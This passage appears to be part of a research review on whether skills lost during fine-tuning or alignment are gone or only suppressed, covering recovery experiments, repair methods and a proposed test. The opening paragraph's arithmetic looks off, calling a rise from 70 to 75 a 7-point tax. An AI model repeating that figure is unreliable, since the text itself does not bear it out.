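The comparison model is hard to choose because a weaker model may learn more slowly for reasons unrelated to the missing skill, which would make the aligned model's gain look more like recovery than it is. An aligned model might also have lost part of a skill but kept enough to relearn the rest quickly, in which case neither "lost" nor "suppressed" fits well. The base model also needs the same examples. If they raise its score from 70 to 75, the ceiling tax is 7 points, even if the aligned model's entire gain was recovery.

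Limiting which parameters can change also limits what training can teach. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that fine-tuning only a model's output layers is enough to reverse spurious forgetting. Zheng and colleagues found that much of the disruption starts in the layers nearest the input, so it isn't obvious that fine-tuning only the output layers would always work.

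Failing to recover a skill with these checks doesn't prove that it is gone. The chess model trained on alternating messages had more ability than its results showed. Loss is more likely on the problems where some RLVR models became locked on one wrong answer, because thousands of attempts and the beginnings of correct solutions often failed to help, but nobody can rule out that another prompt would work.

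### Recovery experiments in 2026

*Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) describes the experiment from that year closest to preference training, which followed one model through three short rounds of training. The model answered questions about passages in Indian languages, and its answers were scored by F1, which compares the words in an answer with those in a reference answer.

| Round | F1 |
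|---|---|
| 1. Rewards from checkable answers | 50.4 |
| 2. Rewards from a judge | 17.7 |
| 3. Imitating the model from round 1 | 47.1 |

The third round recovered about 90% of the loss in 20 steps. The paper cautions that this "is not a restoration", since the answers stayed longer than the earlier model's. Part of the loss may not have been a loss of skill, because F1 penalises extra words in a correct answer. The recovery doesn't establish whether the skill was lost or only suppressed, because the third round trained the later model, at every token, on the words the round 1 model rated as likely, and that could have taught the skill again. A prompt asking for the shortest possible answer would have been a clearer test and taken less compute.

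Other work repairs models without training them further on the old tasks. *HyperRepair* (2026) uses a network to generate a small add-on for each fine-tuned model, based on the model's internal activity. With the add-on, models reached 93.4% of their base models' average score on general tests and kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' average score in their special subjects. The method needs no examples from those subjects and no further optimisation of the damaged model, which makes ordinary relearning unlikely. But the network was trained on repairs to other models, so it could have supplied some of the ability. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) also aims to recover damaged capabilities without retraining. Both papers concern fine-tuning on particular tasks or subjects, not alignment.

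A model can lose abilities and habits at the same time. Thede and colleagues tested models after further training on legal text and found that understanding of a given context barely changed, while robustness suffered most. The completeness of the models' answers also fell after instruction fine-tuning, by 0.9% for Qwen models, 14.1% for Llama and 18.5% for Gemma. A single recovery rate for all of an aligned model's skills would hide such differences.

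None of these studies applied the main checks to a skill that disappeared during safety training. The model that Huang and colleagues trained on 1,000 identical refusals would be a good first test case, since its reasoning scores fell by an average of 30.9 points. A tester could fine-tune it on one worked mathematics solution, then on ten, and score it on both mathematics and science questions. For comparison, the tester should do the same with the reasoning model it came from and with the Qwen model from before the reasoning training, which had never learned to reason at such length. If one solution restored most of the 30.9 points but barely helped the Qwen model, the refusals had mostly suppressed the skill.
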